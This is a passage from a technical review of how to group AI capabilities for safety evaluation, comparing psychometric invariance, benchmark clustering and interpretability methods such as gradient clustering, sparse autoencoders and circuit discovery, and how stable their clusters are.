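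Researchers can't observe the ability itself, so they check the condition indirectly by fitting the equation X = α + λξ + ε to each question, separately for people and for models, and comparing the results. If the loadings λ differ, the question is more strongly related to the ability in one group than in the other. If the loadings match but the starting points α differ, the question is easier for one group at the same level of ability, so comparing average scores would be misleading. DeepMind plans to report the percentage of people a system beats. Both λ and α must match for that percentage to describe a faculty such as memory and not just performance on the chosen tasks.

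The clearest failures are on personality questionnaires. *Position* examines the item "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", which is meant to measure open-mindedness. That trait explained 36% of the variation in answers among 470 people (a loading of 0.60), but only about 6% across 100 runs of GPT-4 (a loading of 0.25). This comparison treats repeated runs of one model as a population of people, which *Position* admits is open to dispute. But *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg, 2024) also concluded that two personality questionnaires did not measure similar traits in people and in three models. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* found that models often agree both that they are introverted and that they are extraverted.

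Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models and found that one component explained 47.1% of the variance in the scores. This component partly reflected how readily a model claimed to have feelings and bodily sensations, and partly how far it avoided socially desirable answers. It had little to do with the traits the questionnaires are meant to measure.

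These results are about how models describe themselves. The questions have no correct answers, and the replies are at best evidence about propensities. A reasoning test may still measure the reasoning of a model that agrees with everything on a personality questionnaire, so evidence against ability categories has to come from tests of ability.

Hou and colleagues provide some evidence that working memory tests measure something different in models than in people, though they did not check this formally. In the digit span test, people hear or see a series of digits and repeat it from memory, whereas a language model still has the digits in its input. Models repeated nine digits correctly 75% of the time, against 33% for people. But when asked to give three digits in reverse order, models succeeded 61% of the time, against 96% for people. Copying is easier for a model than reversing, so the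 score probably reflects something other than memory capacity. The two working memory tasks that Hou and colleagues could compare had a correlation of 0.32 in people and 0.08 in models.

*The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) goes further and argues that differences in architecture make direct cognitive comparison meaningless. One reason it gives is that models have perfect recall of anything in their input. But their trouble with reversed digits suggests that they can't always use what is there. The paper also notes that human tests expect short answers while chatbots are trained to give long ones, so a grader may mark a correct answer wrong. This is a real problem, but a better scoring rule could fix it.

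People and models also find different tasks hard. Most people solve nearly all visual puzzles like those in the benchmark ARC-AGI but score close to chance on graduate science questions, while many models have shown the opposite pattern. Separate scales for puzzle-solving and scientific knowledge could produce both rankings, but a single scale of ability could not. This pattern therefore counts against using one general score for both people and models, but it does not show that either test lacks invariance.

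Harm thresholds depend less on whether human ability categories fit models. If an evaluator wants to know whether a model helps a novice make a known pathogen, the result of interest is the novice's success, whether or not the model's "memory" resembles a person's. Invariance matters when an evaluator uses a model's score on a human test to predict what it will do on other tasks, because the evidence that such predictions work came from testing people.

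### The choice of models

The main objection to score clusters is that they depend on which models an analyst includes. Epoch AI notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlation between benchmarks. Suppose that scores on two tasks both depend on a model's release date, and that each also depends on a separate, unrelated skill. If release date contributes three times as much variance as each skill, the correlation between the scores will be 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. Among models released at about the same time, release date might contribute only a quarter as much variance as each skill, and the correlation would be 0.25/(0.25 + 1) = 0.2. An analyst would probably put the two tasks in one cluster when using the first set of models and in separate clusters when using the second.

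Model size has a similar effect. The main component in Hou and colleagues' scores had a correlation of about 0.8 with the logarithm of the number of parameters. When they removed the effect of size, the component's share of the variance fell from 39% to 27%, so size accounts for only part of this general component.

*From Benchmarks to Skills* tested its factors by dropping 30% of the models at random, and all eight stayed almost the same. This shows that no small set of models was responsible for the result, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a random 70% has much the same mix of dates, sizes and developers as the whole. Leaving out entire families, as Hou and colleagues did, is a stricter test. For safety work, the most useful test would be to check whether clusters found in older models hold in the newest ones.

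It is also unclear which models would make up a representative sample. *Position* points out that one public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, but many are adaptations of the same few and so are not independent test-takers. The data are also sparse. A 2026 attempt to extend Epoch AI's index to four kinds of skill had scores for only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark. Repeated runs of the analysis produced the same four skills only after the analysts built in assumptions, such as that human experts are at least as good as average people at everything and that a new model usually improves on its predecessor.

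### Grouping by what tasks demand

An evaluator can rate the tasks instead of relying on correlations between models. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) describes one such method, ADeLe. Written scales define the levels of demand for each ability, and a language model rates every question on every scale. A question about a failed laboratory procedure might need advanced biological knowledge but only moderate reasoning. The evaluator then tests a model on many rated questions and finds, for each ability, the level of demand at which it succeeds about half the time. These levels make up the model's ability profile, which the evaluator can use to predict how the model will do on new tasks.

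Adding another model to the study doesn't change the other models' profiles, because the scales are fixed beforehand. ADeLe also offers an explanation for some of the conflicting claims about whether AI can reason. According to Cambridge Judge Business School, researchers who disagreed had often used tests that demanded very different levels of the same abilities. For a similar reason, the ADeLe Team objects to a single benchmark score, which is a good guide to real use only if the real tasks resemble the test.

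ADeLe still starts from an expert list. If models rely on a capability that the list leaves out, the ratings won't reveal it, although poor predictions on some group of tasks would suggest a gap. The ratings could also reflect how demanding a task is for people rather than for models. A rater might give reversing three digits the lowest possible score, and many of Hou and colleagues' models would then fail a task that their profiles predicted they could do.

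Another method derives the list of capabilities from the test questions. In *EvalTree* (2025), Zeng and colleagues had a language model write a short description of the skill each question needs. They grouped similar descriptions and divided each group into smaller ones, building a tree that runs from broad capabilities to narrow ones. An evaluator can then look for branches where a model does badly, including some that no benchmark designer named. The tree depends only on the questions and their descriptions, so the number of models tested doesn't affect it.

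The weak point is the assumption that tasks with similar descriptions draw on the same capability. Descriptions can cluster neatly without helping to predict how a model will do on new tasks. *One Capability or Many?* reports a related conflict for benchmarks of economically valuable work, where a test of how the scores are structured and a test of what they predict led to different conclusions. In the earlier example of the programmer and the biologist, if the language model writes "finds the faulty step in a procedure" for both, their tasks will end up on the same branch. If it writes "debugs Python" and "knows molecular biology", they will be far apart. Both sets of descriptions are accurate, but neither is evidence of whether a model that gets better at one task will get better at the other.

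## Deriving groups of capabilities from a model's internals

A model's internals might provide evidence that written task descriptions cannot, because tasks that use the same internal mechanisms should tend to improve together. Researchers usually record something inside the model for each input, then group the inputs whose records are most similar. They have recorded gradients, learning histories and activations, and similarity means something different for each.

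### Gradient clustering

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a confident and correct prediction has a loss near zero. The gradient of the loss lists, for each of the model's parameters, the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases.

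Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, used gradients to look for a model's skills. They conjectured that models learn discrete pieces of knowledge or skill, and reasoned that if a model uses the same piece for two predictions, the two gradients should be large for the same parameters. Their method has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss on each token in a sample of text.
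2. Divide each gradient by its length, so that only its direction matters.
3. Find the angle between each pair of gradients, in radians, and compute their similarity as 1 − angle/π. This is 1 for gradients that point the same way, 0.5 for gradients at right angles and 0 for opposite ones.
4. Apply spectral clustering, which treats the tokens as a network with strong links between similar ones and divides it where the links are weak. The researcher chooses the number of groups.

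Two predictions are similar in this sense if a small training step that improves one would also improve the other. If g₁ and g₂ are the gradients of the loss on the two tokens, a step of size η against g₁ changes the loss on the second token by about −η(g₁ · g₂), so the loss falls when the angle between the gradients is below 90 degrees. This is close to the evaluator's question about the programmer and the biologist, which is whether training on code repair would also improve laboratory troubleshooting.

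Michaud and colleagues used the method to group 10,000 tokens into 400 clusters, with a model of 19 million parameters. They included only tokens that the model had predicted with a probability of at least 90% and could not have predicted by copying an earlier phrase. Comparing all the pairs of tokens, about 50 million, took a few hours on one graphics processor. Many, but not all, of the clusters made sense. Most contained predictions of a single token, usually for the same reason each time, but one contained cases where the model had to continue a numerical sequence.

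The method puts each token in exactly one cluster, which assumes that each prediction uses only one skill. Michaud and colleagues considered this unrealistic. When they compared models of increasing size, the loss on most tokens fell at several sizes instead of dropping once, which suggests that most predictions draw on several skills. Giving advice on a failed laboratory procedure surely draws on more skills than predicting the next word of a sentence. Michaud and colleagues also called the method "neither very principled nor scalable". Each token's gradient contains one number per parameter, so a model with 70 billion parameters would require 70 billion numbers for every token.

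### Clustering by learning history

*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) presents POLCA, a method that groups predictions by when the model learned them and lets one prediction belong to several groups. If the losses on two examples fall at the same moment in training, both may depend on a skill the model has just acquired. But an example's loss combines the effects of every skill involved, so a sudden gain in one skill may not show up in the overall loss curve.

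POLCA therefore splits each example's loss by direction in parameter space. At regular intervals during training, the researchers find the direction in which the loss curves most sharply, keeping each new direction at right angles to the earlier ones. (Technically, these are leading eigenvectors of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss.) Between one saved copy of the model and the next, the change in an example's loss along a direction b is approximately

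(b · g)(b · Δθ) + a correction for curvature

where g is the gradient of the loss on that example and Δθ is the change in the parameters. If the parameters moved 0.2 along b, and the loss had a slope of −3 in that direction, the move lowered the loss by about 0.6 before the correction. Adding up these changes gives a curve for each example and direction. A clustering algorithm then groups the curves separately for each direction, decides how many groups there are, and leaves out examples that fit none. Two examples are similar along a direction if movement in that direction lowered their losses at the same times.

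Kangaslahti and colleagues tested this on a model with 9 million parameters as it learned to add three-digit numbers. They tracked its loss on 5,000 digits of the answers. Clustering the plain loss curves largely separated the digits by position, but it missed carrying, the skill of adding the 1 left over from the previous column. In the cluster with the highest share of carries, only 51.4% of the digits needed one, about what random numbers would give. The highest share was 97.3% with POLCA and 79.2% with an older technique that splits the loss by individual parameters. POLCA clusters along many directions, which gives it more chances to produce a pure cluster, but a cluster along the second direction alone was already 90% carries.

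On English text, using a 40-million-parameter model, POLCA found mostly grammatical groups, such as predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Larger models would be harder to study because finding the directions takes a lot of computation and the method needs copies of the model saved frequently during training. Outsiders rarely have such copies, so in practice only a developer could run POLCA on a leading model.

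Carrying is a skill that the researchers already knew to look for. Chen, Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models*, made a more systematic check by seeing how many known labels a clustering could recover. In their task, a model reads statements such as "r = 1, y = not r, b = not y" and gives the value of one variable. There are five variables in the chain, and working out each one counts as a separate skill. Chen and colleagues clustered 500 examples into five groups, for which guessing would get about 20% right:

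| What they clustered | Labels recovered |
|---|---|
| Activations before training on the task | 25% |
| Activations after training on the task, at the last token | 38% |
| Losses at 120 points in each of 10 training runs | 61% |

The record of how the model learned was therefore much more informative than a snapshot of its activations, though it required ten training runs. The test covered only one simple way of summarising activations, and others might do better. The researchers also defined the "known" skills themselves. Training on the second variable along with the fourth helped the model learn the fourth, but training on the third along with the fourth did not, even though the third comes immediately before the fourth in the chain. Some of the clustering's apparent mistakes may therefore reflect a real difference between the skills the researchers defined and the model's.

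### Sparse autoencoders

At each layer, Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, produces 4,096 numbers for every token. These numbers are hard to interpret because a single one often responds to several unrelated properties of the text. A common explanation is that models represent more properties than they have numbers at each layer. A model can do this if each property corresponds to its own direction in the space of these numbers and the directions overlap slightly. The overlap causes little confusion as long as only a few properties are present at a time.

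A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those directions. It takes the activations x at one layer and computes a much longer list of feature strengths, f, most of which should be zero. It then rebuilds the activations from the features:

f = max(0, Wx + b)

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_K d_K + c

Each d is the direction for one feature, and K is the size of the dictionary. Training on activations from large amounts of text sets W, b, c and the d's so as to minimise

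|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_K)

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features at once. A higher λ gives fewer active features but a less accurate reconstruction. After training, researchers collect the passages that activate each feature most strongly and ask a language model to label what those passages have in common.

*Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026) used a dictionary of about 65,536 features for Llama, 16 for each number in the layer's activation vector. Running an autoencoder typically adds a few percent to the compute needed to run a model of this size. Training one takes more compute, but researchers have published autoencoders for many open models.

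A dictionary of features is not yet a taxonomy of capabilities. A feature labelled "binary search algorithm" is active when the text is about binary search, whether or not the model can carry one out. Whoever trains the autoencoder also chooses the number of features, and a larger dictionary usually divides the same material more finely. For example, Llama's dictionary has a feature for explanations of how long things take, while the smaller dictionary for Google's Gemma 2 2B has a broader one for dates and sequences of numbers. The features an autoencoder finds can also depend on its random starting point.

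### Using features to find gaps in benchmarks

Bohacek and colleagues connect features to capabilities by combining them with test scores. Their method, Competency Gaps, first averages each feature's strength over all the tokens in a question. It then computes two numbers for each feature. Coverage is the feature's total strength on a benchmark divided by the average total for all features, so 1 means average coverage. Performance is the model's average score, with each question weighted by how active the feature was:

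performance = (m₁s₁ + m₂s₂ + …) / (s₁ + s₂ + …)

Here m is the model's score on a question, from 0 to 1, and s is the feature's strength on that question. If a feature has strengths of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on three questions and the model answers only the first correctly, performance on the feature is 0.6, although the model got only a third of the questions right. The method combines benchmarks by averaging their results with equal weight.

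On ten common benchmarks, 314 of Llama's features, about 1%, had essentially no coverage. They included "Regulatory classification and compliance requirements" and "The assistant explaining why it needs more information". Individual benchmarks missed far more, at least 30% of the features in every case but one. A narrow benchmark should miss most features, however, so Bohacek and colleagues had a language model judge from the labels which ones could plausibly affect accuracy on each of the ten benchmarks and two others:

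| Benchmark | What it tests | Relevant features, Gemma 2 2B | Relevant features, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Factual questions | 53.1% | 30.7% |
| AGI Eval | Exams written for people | 48.0% | 33.0% |
| Vectara | Accurate summarising | 44.3% | 34.5% |
| SWE-Bench | Fixing faults in real software | 32.0% | 29.4% |
| Terminal-Bench | Working at a command line | 22.8% | 20.7% |
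| Social IQA | Understanding social situations | 22.6% | 20.9% |
| BBQ | Social bias in answers | 19.7% | 14.2% |
| LogicBench | Logical reasoning | 19.0% | 17.4% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Stereotypes | 15.1% | 11.9% |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 13.6% | 11.2% |
| GSM8K | Arithmetic word problems | 11.8% | 9.8% |
| WinoGrande | Working out what a pronoun refers to | 8.2% | 4.9% |

The column totals show that the average feature was judged relevant to about three of the twelve benchmarks for Gemma and between two and three for Llama. If these judgements are right, features often span more than one of the headings under which people usually report scores. But one language model made the judgements from short labels, and Bohacek and colleagues did not check each judgement by ablation.

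The performance scores are harder to interpret. Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge that a low score may mean the model is weak at something, or just that the feature tends to be active on difficult questions. They tested one case directly, in which Qwen3-4B, a small Chinese model, had a low score on a feature for foreign languages and names. They gave it the same logic puzzle ten times without names and ten times with characters called Omar and Mahmoud. It answered correctly eight times without the names and three times with them. The result suggests a real weakness, but a gap that large would occur about 7% of the time even if the names made no difference.

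Some of Llama's lowest scores were on features such as "The assistant needs to politely reject or redirect inappropriate requests". Declining a request is mostly a propensity, so a taxonomy taken directly from features would mix propensities with capabilities.

### Methods from 2026 on larger models

*The Structure of Quantization Damage in LLMs* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026) grouped whole benchmark tasks, so its result is the closest of these to a capability taxonomy. The study covered nine open models with 0.5 billion to 8 billion parameters. For each of 22 tasks, Hu and Ramachandran recorded how active every attention head (a component that moves information between positions in the text) was compared with its average over all the tasks. Two tasks are similar if the same heads are unusually active or inactive in both.

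In all nine models, formal tasks, such as matching brackets and following algorithms, formed a group separate from the rest. A finer division gave five groups that largely recurred in every model: formal tasks, short completions, reading comprehension, recall of facts, and choosing between answers. The last group combined school science with everyday physical reasoning, and Hu and Ramachandran suggest that the models use one mechanism for multiple-choice questions. This kind of grouping may therefore depend more on a test's format than on its subject, which would be a problem for anyone who wanted to group biological and cyber tasks by the capabilities they require. The groups are also coarse, which may be why they recurred across models when Kang and colleagues' directions did not.

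A single group of tasks may still rely on several mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, looked for circuits, small sets of connections that can reproduce a model's behaviour on a task by themselves. They kept the top 5% of connections, ablated the rest, and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct answer survived. A score of 1 matches the full model, and 0 is no better than ablating everything. In Llama 3.1 8B, a circuit for addition scored 0.92 on addition but −0.17 on remembering which object was in which box. A circuit derived from a mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task. Most of its connections came from one or the other of the circuits for the separate tasks, so it was largely two mechanisms combined. An evaluator who found one circuit that worked for both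 cyber and biological tasks therefore could not conclude from this alone that the tasks share a mechanism.

Even variants of a single task can use different circuits. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for recalling the first object in a list scored 0.93 on that task but 0.27 on recalling the eighth. Rai and colleagues therefore group examples before looking for circuits. They estimate how much each connection contributes to the answer on each example, then cluster examples that depend on the same connections. The clustering separated different tasks perfectly, and it also separated the seven pairs of variants in which neither variant's circuit worked on the other. For the other 129 pairs, the clusters were not consistently better than random splits, even though the researchers gave the algorithm the number of variants.

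*Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic* (Goudarzi, Zamanifard et al., 2026) studied the largest models, eight open ones with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each model solved 3,800 mathematics problems and then processed its own solutions again while the researchers recorded its activity. They kept three averages for each component: two measures of activation strength, and activation strength multiplied by gradient size. These summaries are far shorter than full gradients, which makes the method practical for larger models. The method treats two solutions as similar if they activate the same components to a similar degree.

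The resulting clusters matched the problems' topics poorly. Their adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for random ones, was 0.10, compared with 0.38 for clusters based on the words of the same solutions. Solutions in the same cluster more often shared an approach, such as checking every case or isolating an unknown, than a topic. Two language models used as judges found a specific shared approach in 77% and 82% of the clusters, but in only 11% and 6% of comparison sets drawn from different clusters.

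Goudarzi and colleagues also asked the models to solve the same problem in different ways. The different approaches fell into more than one cluster for 60% to 96% of the problems, depending on the model, while rewording a problem left it in the same cluster at least 70% of the time in seven of the eight models. The real difference between the effects of changing the approach and rewording the problem is probably smaller, because a problem counted as shifting if any of its two or three approaches was in a different cluster, whereas each rewording was counted separately. Solutions that use the same approach may also have similar length and layout, which could affect the recorded activity. Still, this is the best evidence so far that a model's internal groups can differ from a benchmark's headings, though it covers only mathematics.

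### Access, scale and dangerous capabilities

| Method | Two inputs are similar if | What an evaluator needs | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient clustering | a training step on one would help the other | parameters | 33 million parameters |
| POLCA | the model learned them at the same times along one direction | many saved copies from training | 40 million |
| Competency Gaps | the same features are active | activations and an autoencoder | 8 billion |
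| Clustering by attention heads | the same heads are unusually active or inactive | activations | 8 billion |
| Clustering by connections | the same connections contribute to the answer | activations and gradients | 8 billion |
| Clustering of replayed solutions | the same components are active to a similar degree | activations and gradients | 14 billion |

None of these studies grouped tasks that would test for a dangerous capability, such as planning a cyberattack or troubleshooting work with a pathogen. They used arithmetic, grammar, general benchmarks and school or competition mathematics. Bohacek and colleagues came closest when they found that "computer security" was among the features with the least coverage in SWE-Bench. None of the twelve software projects in that benchmark is a security project. This gap makes a high score on SWE-Bench weak evidence of a model's skill at security,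 but finding the gap doesn't show what the model can do.

Applying these methods to dangerous tasks would be technically possible, at least on open models, but some of them work only after a model has acquired the capability. Michaud and colleagues excluded tokens that their model predicted badly, because it might have no mechanism for predicting them. Rai and colleagues used only tasks that a model could do with reasonable accuracy. If a model still fails at most steps of making a pathogen, neither method could show which of its other skills will contribute once it succeeds.

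## Checking that internal clusters are stable

An internal cluster may depend as much on the method used to find it as on the model. Suppose OpenAI had to add safeguards whenever a model became too strong in some cluster, and the cluster disappeared when someone repeated the analysis with a different random seed. The company's obligations would then depend on chance. A developer could also run the analysis several times and report whichever result required the least work. The cluster could also disappear when the analysis used a feature dictionary of a different size or was repeated on the next model.

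An evaluator can look for these problems in four steps:

1. Repeat the analysis with new random seeds, the numbers that determine where training starts, and see which groups come back.
2. Change the size of the dictionary or the number of clusters, and see which groups survive.
3. Run the same analysis with random values in place of something the method or the model should have learned, and check that the results get worse.
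4. Carry the groups over to the next model, and check that the same tasks still belong together.

A cluster that passes a stability check may still be the wrong one. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that if different runs disagree, they must also be poor at finding any "true" features. But runs can agree without having found true features. Hu and Ramachandran's group of multiple-choice tasks appeared in all nine of their models, but it may reflect the format of the tests.

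### New seeds

The best-known test of this kind concerns sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. Each feature has one direction that detects it and another that rebuilds the activations from it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. They paired the features in one dictionary with those in another to maximize the average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. They did this separately for the detecting and rebuilding directions, and counted a feature as shared if both pairings matched it to the same counterpart, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

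Two dictionaries of 131,000 features for the same layer of Llama 3 8B shared only about 30% of them. For a much smaller model, Pythia 160M, two dictionaries of about 33,000 features shared 42%. When nine Pythia dictionaries were trained with different seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, while its nearest counterpart responded to characters inside longer, often foreign, words. An evaluator who used a single run would therefore miss some sensible categories.

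Matches below the 0.7 cut-off can be misleading. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two paired features with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, one of which responded to medical topics and the other to mathematical expressions and code. The paper also reports that more training data makes features more reproducible. In one design, the share of features that matched those of an autoencoder trained on 500 million tokens rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. The autoencoders trained on less data reconstructed the model's activations almost as well, so accurate reconstruction is poor evidence that features are reproducible.

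### The same plane with different axes

The main reply to Paulo and Belrose is that unstable features may be different descriptions of the same thing. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The unstable features often responded to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. They rarely reappeared individually, but together they covered a similar region of activation space across runs. The main directions in that region from one run accounted for another run's unstable features almost as well as they accounted for the first run's.

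A two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose that part of a model's activity lies in a plane. One autoencoder learns three features in that plane, with directions at 0°, 120° and 240°. Another, with a different seed, learns features at 60°, 180° and 300°. Each feature is 60° from its nearest neighbours in the other dictionary, which is a cosine of 0.5, so none of them match. Yet both dictionaries can rebuild any activation in the plane exactly:

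| Activation of length 1, pointing at | First dictionary | Second dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 × the 0° feature | 1 × the 60° feature + 1 × the 300° feature |
| 60° | 1 × the 0° feature + 1 × the 120° feature | 1 × the 60° feature |
| 120° | 1 × the 120° feature | 1 × the 60° feature + 1 × the 180° feature |

If activations point in every direction equally often, neither dictionary is better, and the seed decides which one the autoencoder learns.

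Suppose one task produces the activation at 0° and another the activation at 120°. In the first dictionary the tasks have no feature in common, but in the second they both use the feature at 60°. An evaluator who grouped tasks by their active features could therefore separate them after one run and group them together after another. The angle between the two activations is 120° in both cases, so a grouping based on that angle would not change, and neither would a coarse category that contained every task in the plane.

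This is a reason to trust coarse internal categories more than fine ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, similarly reports that fewer than half of features often recur across seeds, while broader clusters of meaning may be more consistent. But a coarse category may be too broad for safety evaluation. If a plane contained both routine laboratory advice and advice on making a pathogen more dangerous, an evaluator would still have to separate the two, and the stable category would not help with that.

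Gerasimov and colleagues checked their explanation on artificial data, where 20 of the 100 true features lay in a single plane. They recovered features outside the plane almost every time, but recovered those in it only about a quarter of the time. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove every unstable feature in a real model has the same cause. The unstable features in GPT-2 also occupied a region much larger than a plane. By their measure of how widely directions are spread, these features covered about 60% of the available dimensions, which is far too much to treat as one category.

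They also found that unstable features matter less to the model's predictions. Switching off four times as many unstable features as stable ones did much less damage. This result is less reassuring for dangerous capabilities, because the test measured average performance on general web text. A feature essential for work with pathogens would hardly affect that average.

Some of the instability comes from the design of the autoencoder, and researchers can reduce that part. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports more similar dictionaries across seeds after tying the direction that detects each feature to the direction that rebuilds it. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several runs and built a new dictionary from those that recurred most often, with almost no loss in reconstruction quality. Longer training helped, but the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8%, even with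 10 billion tokens.

### Different dictionary sizes

A taxonomy could be stable across new seeds and still depend on the chosen number of features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared dictionaries for GPT-2 with between 768 and 98,304 features. They added features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measured the change in reconstruction. A feature that improved the reconstruction carried information the smaller dictionary lacked, while one that worsened it overlapped heavily with what the smaller dictionary already represented. In the dictionary with 1,536 features, 657 had no close counterpart in the 768-feature dictionary, including one for the phrase "make sure".

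Larger dictionaries can also combine simpler features into one. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 features and found that many broke down into simpler parts. A feature for Albert Einstein, for example, combined directions for science, famous people and Germany. The breakdown was approximate, since the simpler parts accounted for about 55% of the variation in the original directions.

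These combinations appear because of the pressure to use few features at once. A model that represents three colours and three shapes needs only six features, but describing a blue square takes two of them. A dictionary with room for nine can give each combination its own feature and use just one at a time. Similarly, a small dictionary might have separate features for biology and troubleshooting, while a larger one has a feature for troubleshooting in biology. The larger dictionary would seem to support an expert's harm category and the smaller one an ability category, even though both describe the same model.

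Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size is right and that researchers should choose one to suit the task. This is sensible for exploring a model, but a regulator would need to fix the size in advance or use only features that persist across sizes. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), about 73% of the features in a dictionary of 4,096 had a match in every larger dictionary tested. Small dictionaries were also more consistent across seeds. Two runs with 512 features matched on 91.8% of them, compared with 54.5% for runs with 32,768. Size may not explain the whole difference, because the largest dictionary also used twice as many features at a time, and Paulo and Belrose found that using more features at a time also reduces overlap.

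### Random baselines

An evaluator also needs to know what the method finds when there is little to find. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, replaced the parameters of language models with random numbers and trained autoencoders on the randomized models. They scored each feature's label by how well a language model could use it to predict where the feature would be active. In many cases, features from the random models scored about as well as features from trained models. Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks preserve simple patterns in the text, such as the presence of a particular word. A high-scoring label is therefore weak evidence that a feature is part of something the model has learned to do.

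Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the analysis with new seeds on a trained GPT-2 and a random one. Many of the trained model's features reappeared, but few of the random model's did. This was a better test than scoring the features' descriptions, since the random model's features could still score well.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a real model and compared ordinary autoencoders with baselines that were restricted in what they could learn. In one baseline, each feature's direction had to stay close to its random starting point. The baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, and the ordinary autoencoders scored 0.90. For picking out a known concept with one feature, the scores were 0.69 and 0.72 respectively. For editing one fact about a subject without disturbing others, they were 0.73 and 0.72.

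These directions were only partly random, though. They had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting points, so training could determine up to 36% of each direction's squared length (1 − 0.8²). When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the score for editing facts fell to around 0.6. They present the result as a reason to distrust the benchmarks, and it is a good one, but it doesn't show that autoencoders learn nothing.

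Their experiment with artificial data is more worrying for safety. They created 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others, and tested four autoencoder designs. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the best recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were common ones. Detailed text about making weapons is presumably rare in autoencoder training data, so autoencoders may miss the features that matter most for a dangerous capability.

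Evaluators can't yet settle which dictionary should define the categories by picking the one with the highest benchmark score, because current benchmarks are unreliable. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined SAEBench, the standard set of tests for autoencoders. Two of its scores, which measure the effects of switching off features linked to a concept, could fall as an autoencoder received more training. On one of these, a perfect dictionary, made from the known features of artificial data, ranked below 11 of 35 trained ones. On several scores, the best of four similar designs was different for each of three training seeds. Even the most reliable test, which used 113 datasets where an older version used five, distinguished poorly between similar designs.

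### The next model

Some researchers expect models' internal representations to converge as models improve, which would make it easier to carry groups over from one model to another. The best evidence for shared features comes from Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*. They trained one dictionary for four models of about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. It explained 96.6% as much variance as separate dictionaries. They then froze the dictionary and connected a newer Qwen model with a different architecture. Reconstruction was 97% as good as with that model's own dictionary. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) also extended a shared dictionary to a model from a new family. The inputs that most strongly activated a feature in different models had a median overlap of 57%.

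Training encouraged some of this agreement, because Ognev and colleagues rewarded the dictionary when one model's features could rebuild another's activations. A label that fitted a feature well in one model usually fitted it in the others, but scores for the feature's effect on the output had an average correlation of only 0.48 between models. Two models could therefore share a feature for laboratory equipment while only one used it to give good advice.

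In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) found a similar split when they gave 800 reasoning problems to 16 models from eight families. They used a measure that is close to 1 when two models arrange the same inputs in similar ways. It averaged 0.875 in the layers before a simple classifier could tell whether the model would answer correctly, but only 0.274 in later layers. Models with random parameters were more alike overall (0.864) than trained ones (0.612), so models with similar representations don't necessarily have similar abilities.

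Comparing models can also reveal what is new. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, trained a joint dictionary for two models and reserved part of it for features that only one model could use. They found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen, one for American exceptionalism in Llama, and one for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B. These are propensities rather than capabilities, but the same method might detect a new capability that fits no category in an old taxonomy. Any such finding would need a follow-up test, because on artificial data the reserved features included more false alarms than those of a standard joint dictionary.

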